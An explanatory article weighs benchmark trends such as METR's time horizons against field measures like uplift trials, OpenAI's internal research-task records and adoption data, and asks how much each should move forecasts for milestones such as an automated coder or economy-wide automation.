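# Real-world automation measures as checks on benchmark-based AI timeline forecasts

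## Two kinds of evidence about AI progress, and what the forecasts date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated point, such as doing all the programming at the company that builds it. Forecasters have two kinds of evidence. The first is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A forecaster can plot the scores of successive AI systems and extend the line. The second comes from real work, and includes how long people's tasks take with and without AI, what clients will accept, whom firms hire, and how much an economy produces. For some years, benchmark trends have suggested that AI will soon take over large categories of work. Studies of real work have often found smaller effects, and forecasters disagree about how much those findings should change their dates.

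### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast. AI systems soon "saturate" a new test, meaning that they come close to a perfect score, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) pointed out that this leaves no long trend to extrapolate. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

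The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays people with relevant expertise, who average about five years of experience, to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent (a language model with tools, left to act over many steps) six times on each task. Last, it fits a logistic curve, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

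P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the human time for the task, H is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the success probability falls as T increases. When T equals H, the formula gives a success probability of one half. METR also uses this curve to calculate an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than H.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The horizon also reflects a 50% success rate averaged across tasks, so an agent's chances on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from METR's testers, who start each task without knowing the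 project, like a new hire. Someone who already knew it would often finish much sooner.

METR's horizon estimates have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found nearly the same doubling time, 196 days, on a larger set of tasks. Growth since 2024 has been faster, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

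The newest time-horizon estimates are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little to set an upper bound. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times; METR relied on estimates for the rest. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

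The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably made some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 easier to achieve, but it is less of a concern for the trend past 30 minutes.

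Benchmark extrapolation, which means extending such a trend until it reaches a level that stands for some milestone, takes little arithmetic. If the horizon today is H₀, the milestone needs a horizon of H*, and the horizon doubles every d months, then

months to the milestone = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the requirement for full automation of coding at an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as putting Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours in early 2026. Getting from 4 hours to 2,000 requires about nine doublings, or three years at four months each, which gives a date of early 2029. Kokotajlo's own median in April 2026 was mid-2028, because the project's model does not hold the doubling time fixed. In that update he also lowered his requirement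 from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change removed 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. The data determine the pace of such a forecast, but the threshold is a judgement.

Even the pace of progress can change after a forecast is made. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, recalls that when she made her forecasts for 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon of any model, at about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours.

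### From capability to economic effect

Several things have to happen between a good test score and a visible change in the economy. An AI system has to be able to do a task, people have to use it for that task, the use has to save them time, the saved time has to lead to more or better output, and this has to happen on a large enough scale across enough firms. Each real-world measure tracks a different point in this sequence.

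| Stage | What researchers look for | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI can do the task | Benchmarks, tests built from paid work |
| Use | Whether people give it the task | Usage records, surveys |
| Time saved | Hours with AI against hours without | Field trials, surveys |
| Output | More or better finished work | Field trials, company records |
| Economy-wide effect | Changes in jobs, wages and production | Employment and output data |

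Field trials compare people doing their real work with and without AI, often with random assignment. They measure uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a worker gets done, so 1.0 means no effect. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) recounts METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, a speed uplift of about 0.84. Becker points out that uplift has an advantage over a test score, which stops at 100%, because a worker who is twice as fast with AI can still become five times as fast.

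Tests built from paid work give an AI system assignments that professionals would normally do, and people then compare its work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects and reports an automation rate, which is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. GDPval covers a range of occupations and reports how often expert graders prefer the AI's work to the professional's or rate the two as equal.

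Surveys record what workers think they gain from AI. Usage records, mostly held by AI companies, show what people ask the systems to do and sometimes how often the systems succeed. Employment and output data cover whole economies and show AI's effect only after all the earlier steps on the path from capability to economic impact. Economists often compare these data with exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or perform, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure is a measure of capability, even when it appears in a study of jobs.

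AI can speed up tasks more than it raises the value of the work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason is that people take on less valuable tasks that AI has made quick to do. A researcher might now build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long, and the dashboard may not matter much to the project. These figures are self-reported, and METR suspects they are too high.

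Shrinkage can begin before anyone uses the system. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can check. For this reason, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from METR's own list of such differences that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a system that fails a self-contained version of a task is unlikely to manage the messier version found in a job. Because of these differences, though, a score is better evidence of what AI cannot yet do than of what it can do in an office.

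### What the forecasts date

Two forecasters who seem to disagree about timelines may be predicting the dates of different events. The nearest of the usual milestones is the automation of coding inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project calls this the Automated Coder and defines it as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Automating AI research requires more than automating coding, because it also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. The project calls a system that can take over that whole process the Superhuman AI Researcher.

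Automation of most remote work extends beyond the AI industry to all kinds of work done at a computer. The project's closest milestone to this is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than most remote jobs require. A large economic effect, such as a lasting jump in output growth or a steep fall in demand for human labour, is a different sort of event because it depends on firms, customers and regulators as well as on what the systems can do.

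The forecast dates differ by milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the project's November 2026 update, in which all its forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sometime in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A measure that is informative about one of these events can be nearly useless for another. For the Automated Coder, the most direct evidence would be what a company would give up to keep its AI, and a little of this evidence exists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers there, asked what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. The Automated Coder milestone would require a company to be willing to give up all of its software engineers. The question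 was hypothetical and covered a short period, but the answers are on the same scale as the milestone, unlike a time horizon. National employment figures could hardly help here, because the leading AI companies employ too few engineers to show up in them.

Coding ability is a less reliable guide to research ability. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Measuring the models' time horizon on programming tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

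Individual productivity can also rise much more than the pace of a whole company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Treating the staff figure as the speed of AI progress would overstate it by a factor of six. Both figures are useful for dating the automation of AI research, but they are little help in predicting when an accounting firm will need fewer accountants.

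### Gaps in level and gaps in slope

If a forecaster accepts that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks, the effect on the forecast date depends on whether the shortfall is in the level of performance or in its rate of improvement.

With a gap in level, real performance trails the benchmark by a constant factor and grows at the same rate. For example, if the length of task an AI can usefully do at work is a quarter of its benchmark horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months, real performance reaches any given milestone two doublings, or eight months, late. The delay is the same whether the milestone was one year away or five.

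With a gap in slope, real performance grows more slowly than benchmark performance, and the delay is longer for more distant milestones. For example, if the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real one every six, from the same starting point, a milestone three doublings away arrives in 18 months instead of 12, and one nine doublings away arrives in 54 months instead of 36. If real performance also starts at a quarter of the benchmark level, the more distant milestone is eleven doublings away and takes 66 months.

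Time horizons can differ in level but follow similar trends. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the upper end of METR's task suite, while its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, at most a quarter as long. Yet METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. METR summarizes the results as similar trends with different absolute horizons.

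Naam argues that both gaps appear in real work. From figures OpenAI and Google released on their own research tasks, he estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80% of the time. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Gaps of this size need not invalidate a benchmark forecast, because each amounts to little more than five doublings, or about 21 months at the four-month pace.

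Part of the difference may also come from how human task times are measured. Naam notes that an expert in a field can finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If the companies' estimates assume people who know the work, this could account for up to a factor of ten. Forecasters should also avoid adjusting for the gap twice, since those who require a one-year horizon before calling coding automated may already have allowed for real work being harder than the test.

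The slope matters more for distant milestones, and the evidence on it is thin. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predict, but the comparison covers only four months, from June to October 2026. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. A four-month doubling time would have multiplied that length by 3.4, and the published percentages are too coarse to show whether it grew that much. The tasks may also have changed, if researchers gave agents harder work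 as the agents improved.

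## The view that weak field results should push forecasts later

Some people respond to the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance on real work by expecting milestones later than benchmark trends imply. Most of them accept that scores are rising quickly and do not predict that AI progress will stall, but they doubt that forecasters can use the scores to predict when milestones will arrive.

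Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to grade, but paid work is often neither. A lawyer has to find out what the client wants, and it may take years to learn whether a contract was any good. Where researchers have looked at both, AI has looked less capable on real work. Programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI, software maintainers would have rejected much of the AI-written code that passed automated tests, and AI agents failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index at its launch. On this view, a date forecast from benchmarks is therefore too early unless the gap is closing.

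The gap could last because AI companies improve their models partly by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that pass an automatic check. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says METR and others have found that the amount of such feedback best predicts where AI will improve fastest. Tasks that can be checked automatically are easy both to put in a benchmark and to train on. If the finding is right, benchmark scores will tend to rise faster than performance on work that no program can check.

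### From capability to impact

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the most developed account of why good benchmark scores take so long to change an economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" despite their enormous effects. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, such as language models; building products on those methods; deciding to use the products; and spreading that use through the economy. They argue that the speed of progress is limited at each stage, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

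Benchmarks measure AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam puts too much weight on knowledge of the law, where language models are strong, and too little on the practical skills lawyers use every day, which are hard to test in a standard format. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could practise law.

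Turning a model into a product also requires reliability. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists the gap between capability and reliability as one reason that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. A system can be capable of every step in a job and still need someone to check all its work. If a job has 20 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish correctly 82% of the time.

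People then have to learn to use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Changes to organizations and laws are even harder to predict, because many people have to agree to them. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only modestly to productivity over ten years also supports later forecasts.

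Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI progress to slow down. They told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that a weak release was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. This makes their position hard to test with benchmarks. Because it is about economic and social effects, it also gives little guidance on when an AI company could stop employing programmers, and they give no probabilities.

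### How much time the missing abilities add

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quantified similar doubts about a milestone inside AI companies. It helped write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast was for the Superhuman Coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many coding agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

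In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz explains that FutureSearch's median date for a Superhuman Coder was 2033. Two other forecasters on the project, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, had medians of 2030 and 2028. All three extended the same benchmark trend to the point where AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research programming tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours. They differed in their estimates of how long it would take to get from there to a Superhuman Coder.

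| What remains after the benchmark | AI Futures (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing over 20,000 lines of code in a very large project | 3 | 11 |
| Doing so from a vague description, without tests to check against | 4.5 | 18.3 |
| Running parallel projects, at the required cost and speed | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 18.3 | 57.5 |

The sum is only a rough guide, since some of this progress could happen at the same time. Still, it shows that FutureSearch expected getting from the benchmark to the milestone to take about three times as long, or a little over three years longer.

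The largest disagreement was about work without automatic feedback. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, producing training examples or checking the AI's answers may also take about six months, which would slow the development of an AI that can do the task. FutureSearch also thought that very large code changes might need new training methods, and that the cost of running models would fall about tenfold a year, while AI Futures had assumed about fiftyfold. Among the unforeseen difficulties, it worried most about how a team of agents would divide up a project and combine the results.

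The two groups agreed on much of the evidence. AI Futures had written that progress on easily graded tasks kept surprising its forecasters, while real-world impact was smaller than they expected. FutureSearch gave that observation more weight. It was also very uncertain, and its 80% interval for the arrival of a Superhuman Coder ran from 2027 to after 2050.

FutureSearch had further reasons to expect delays after coding was automated. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) pointed out that real experiments can take weeks or months to give results, however fast the programming is. They also doubted that AI companies would devote most of their resources to internal research when they could sell products, and they thought a slower path would give governments more time to intervene.

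Later evidence weakens the doubt about companies' priorities. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (October 2025), FutureSearch judged that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on coding agents to speed up its own research, and that OpenAI had moved towards consumer products. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. This is a large commitment to internal use, though it does not amount to most of the company's resources.

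### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

The same OpenAI report contains some of the best recent evidence for later dates. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that its researchers gave them between January and July 2026. It grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and recorded whether a researcher had to step in. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

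In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, Naam counted only the successes without human help. The agents succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and found July's results similar to the average for the whole period.

Naam compared the 80% time horizon he found in OpenAI's research with what benchmarks would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores on many benchmarks into an index, and its rule of thumb is that every five additional points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have had an 80% horizon of around 4 hours, 16 times as long as Naam's figure. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times as long.

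These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam's 4-hour figure is inferred from an index, not taken from a METR measurement of that model. Naam also acknowledges that the tasks differ. METR gives an agent complete instructions and leaves it alone, while a researcher may start with a vague request and plan to refine it along the way. Some interventions may therefore happen because the researcher changed course, not because the agent failed. OpenAI also excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, and it is hard to know whether agents did better or worse on those. There is probably still a real gap, but its size is uncertain.

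Naam sees no sign that AI is close to improving itself without people, which would require it to string together many research tasks, some lasting weeks or months. He cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. He still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, and writes that he could well be the next forecaster to underestimate it.

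### Adding a delay or rejecting the trend

People who expect later dates make two claims. The weaker one is that the benchmark trend is sound but the milestone lies further along it, so a forecaster should add a delay, as FutureSearch did. Forecasters can also use Naam's ratios this way. At a doubling time of four months, the 16-fold gap would add 16 months and the 44-fold gap about 22. Either delay would be meaningful for a forecast of 2028 but would not move it to the 2040s.

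The stronger claim is that the benchmark trend measures the wrong thing. If practising law depends mainly on skills that the bar exam leaves out, a model could go from the top 10% to a perfect score without getting much closer to replacing a lawyer. Adding a fixed number of months to a forecast based on such scores would not correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim about the economy, though they do not deny that benchmarks track progress in AI methods.

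Rejecting the benchmark trend does not by itself justify a later date. It removes one reason to expect AI to automate work soon, so the forecaster needs another basis for a date. Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of earlier technologies, which is why they expect automation to take decades. Someone who rejects the benchmarks without accepting that history should be more uncertain, allowing for both earlier and later dates.

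Pushing forecasts back by a fixed delay is enough only if field results trail benchmarks but improve at the same rate. The rising success rates that OpenAI reported are evidence against the idea that benchmark gains are unrelated to real research. However, Naam's ratio of OpenAI's benchmark horizon to its research-task horizon rose from 16 in the September essay to 33 in his later comparison, because the benchmark horizon roughly doubled while the research-task horizon stayed near 15 minutes. This suggests that field results are improving more slowly than benchmarks, though the period is short and the benchmark horizon is inferred.

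### Changes of view during 2026

The best-known reversal was by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work properly. FutureSearch thought his case against short timelines was better than its own for readers who knew the field. Wiblin recounts that two months later Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His reversal was about programming, and in the remarks Wiblin quotes he does not give a new date for AI that can do other jobs.

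Wiblin was preparing an episode on why timelines were getting longer when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and he now calls the episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published. Sceptics had argued that agents would need some new ability, such as learning continually from experience. Wiblin saw no progress on any of these supposed obstacles, and thinks more data and computing power simply made errors at each step rare enough for delegation to save time. This weakens the argument from reliability, since ordinary capability progress seems to have fixed part of the problem. He still regards the difference between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in AI forecasting.

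Narayanan has narrowed his claim without abandoning it. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He also acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before other professions. But he maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and in Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* he still expected the main effects to take decades.

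FutureSearch keeps its April 2025 article online as a record of what it predicted, so the article's 2033 median may not be its current forecast.

### What an opponent would deny

An opponent can accept nearly every measurement above and still reject the later dates. One objection is that the measurements describe old systems. METR's early-2025 trial took place months before the release of the agents that changed Karpathy's mind, so its result may be a poor guide to what programmers can do now. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's figures, which run to July 2026.

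An opponent would also say that the gap between benchmark and field results is closing. Agents now succeed more often on real research tasks than they did in January, and Wiblin's explanation of the improvement in coding suggests that a modest fall in errors can suddenly make long tasks worth delegating. If the same happens in other kinds of work, an 80% horizon that has barely moved for several months is weak evidence about the next year. The argument for later dates depends on the gap persisting until the milestone, and its current size cannot establish that.

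The remaining dispute is whether AI must spread through the economy before the milestone can arrive. It must for a large rise in output, but a company can automate its own programming without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, AI would already be speeding up its own development while most of the economy has yet to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. That reply is much stronger for deployment across the economy than for programming inside a single company, where the AI's developer also decides how to use it.

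## The view that field measures trail capability and should move dates little

Other forecasters accept that field results are weak but hardly change their dates. They argue that figures for adoption, output and growth reflect what earlier AI systems did for people who were still learning to use them. They think estimates of when AI will be able to do a job should be based on what the newest systems can do and how fast they are improving. They would expect weak economic figures whether widespread automation was a few years away or several decades away, so such figures do little to help them judge which is more likely.

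### Leading and lagging indicators

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's test of professional tasks, makes this argument. It calls the usual measures of AI's economic impact, such as adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth attributed to AI, lagging indicators because an invention often takes years or decades to spread through an economy, while regulations, habits and procedures change around it. Its historical examples are electricity, airplanes and computers. OpenAI's announcement of the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), adds the internet and smartphones, which took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread adoption. A capability test can show that AI matters economically before many people have adopted it.

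The historical cases support the claim that field measures trail capability, but they are little help in estimating by how long. A forecaster can use a leading indicator to date an event only if its lead time is known, and in these cases the lead ranges from about a decade to several decades. The cases also include only technologies that succeeded. A technology that did well in tests but never spread would have had equally poor adoption figures in its early years.

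The argument also applies to only some field measures. GDP and employment figures reflect AI's effects only after adoption, but a trial that gives programmers a current AI tool can measure those effects without that delay. OpenAI's own researchers had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks their agents completed, and slow adoption does not explain that. Part of the gap between benchmark and workplace performance comes from the context that tests supply. GDPval gives a model the full context of each task in the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance gets worse with less context. Treating the whole gap as lag therefore produces forecast dates that are too early.

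### Automation inside an AI company

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that an AI company need not wait for wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts as evidence that AI spreads slowly. The project responds that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that they did so mostly without their institutions' involvement. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use their newest models immediately, so worries about slow adoption apply much less to them.

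Field measures from inside AI companies still deserve attention because they are the most relevant ones for the Automated Coder. Epoch AI analysed the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

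The AI Futures Project accepts that this kind of evidence should affect its dates. In a discussion of its April 2026 update, it wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better than METR's time-horizon trend. By August, its forecasters were giving uplift more weight than time horizon or revenue.

The argument fails for forecasts of economy-wide automation because other firms do have to change how they work. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but expects advanced AI to help overcome them. Even once that AI exists, the barriers would take time to overcome, and a forecaster can't estimate how long from the speed of research inside an AI company.

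The two sides also disagree about how to measure adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor guide to importance, since Amazon is important even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. This is a fair point about influence but a weaker one about automation, because once AI has taken over a large share of work, people must be spending far fewer hours on that work.

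### Thresholds of reliability

A low score can also hide steady improvement. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results, an improvement that raises a 50% success rate to 73% would raise a 2% rate to only about 5%. A result near zero, like the Remote Labor Index's at its launch, is therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will succeed at most such projects.

Economists have another reason to expect sudden change, since AI may save no time until it is fairly reliable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that must all succeed. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but if it does several consecutive steps (a "chain"), the person checks only the last one. A longer chain needs less checking per step but is more likely to fail.

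Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, checking any chain takes two hours, and a failed chain has to be run and checked again. If AI gets each step right with probability p, and its own running time costs nothing, then for a chain of k steps

average checking time = 2 / p^k hours

At 80% reliability per step, no chain saves time, so people do the whole job by hand in ten hours. At about 83%, two chains of five steps also take ten hours, and the firm could switch from giving AI none of the steps to giving it all of them. At 90%, a single chain of ten steps needs only 5.7 hours of human time, and at 95% only 3.3. The use of AI can jump at the threshold, while the time saved grows quickly from zero. A trial conducted just below the threshold would find no benefit, even though raising reliability by several percentage points would bring a large one.

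Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT Sloan that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches this point. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) likewise finds that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together, even when AI improves smoothly.

In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell reaches a similar result with a different argument. In his model, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks that AI could do for them. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who lets AI write the code. If a job is half writing and half debugging, and people debug unfamiliar code at half their usual speed, the extra debugging uses up all the time saved. Trammell concludes that automating the second half of a job should have a much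 larger effect than automating the first.

These models show how a threshold could arise, but the evidence that real jobs have one is indirect. Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of occupational tasks with Anthropic's data on what people use its AI for. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Where the steps suited to AI were scattered through a job, AI did a smaller share of them. This supports the idea of chaining, but the study did not observe output jumping once AI reached a given reliability. For most occupations, a language model also had to supply the order of the tasks, although the findings held in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

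Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for sudden jumps in capability itself. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%, while the slope they estimated from METR's data implies a drop to about 34%. Leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They conclude that AI is improving gradually across many tasks, like a rising tide, rather than suddenly mastering one group after another.

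Their findings also show that a fast doubling time can accompany modest progress. At a fixed success rate, the length of task that AI could complete doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But because success falls slowly with task length, a gain of about ten percentage points in the success rate produced more than five doublings. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

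This is good evidence against AI going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding across large areas of text-based work within a year. It does not rule out a threshold in use, because Demirer and colleagues' model produces one even when reliability improves smoothly. An average can also hide abrupt changes on individual tasks, since a model may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others of similar length, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. The tasks in the workers' study also came with all the necessary information and called for answers of no more than 700 words, so the study is a poor guide to how agents will do on long projects.

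Even if thresholds exist, they do not justify leaving a forecast unchanged. A forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold is cannot tell from a weak result whether AI is just below it or far below it, and so should allow for a wider range of dates, including later ones.

### Studies of older systems

The objection that field studies describe old systems has some merit. If time horizons double every four months, a study with year-old data describes systems with an eighth of today's horizon. Consistent with this, METR found a slowdown in its early-2025 trial and a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a later experiment. METR thinks the later figures understate the speed-up because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

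This objection can be raised against almost any study, because a newer model will nearly always be out by the time anyone reads it. The AI Futures Project called the study of doctors "already obsolete" after a year, yet used it as evidence of rapid adoption and wrote that this and similar figures were the lowest they would ever be. If forecasters dismiss weak results as out of date and treat strong ones as minimums, no study can count against a short timeline.

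They can avoid this by saying beforehand what a study of current systems should find. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update makes this possible, because in it Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at AI companies 2 times as fast (an uplift of 2) and that the amount of uplift above 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, uplift would be about 3 in January 2027 and a little over 6 in August 2027.

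The starting value matters as much as the growth rate. Kokotajlo treats METR's estimate of 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift. From that value, the same doubling time gives an uplift of only 1.2 after a year. Someone who gave a growth rate but no starting value could claim that either result confirmed the forecast.

The two sides must also disagree about the prediction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. That prediction is bold and has a deadline, but it would not settle this dispute, because people who expect later dates also expect AI to improve fastest where checking is easy.

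### What would count against the view

The clearest test would be a series of randomized trials inside AI companies, using the newest models and giving enthusiasts no way to opt out. If uplift were still around 2 in August 2027, while benchmark horizons had kept doubling every four months and were eight times as long as a year earlier, neither slow adoption nor outdated systems could explain the result. Forecasters should then move their dates for the Automated Coder later.

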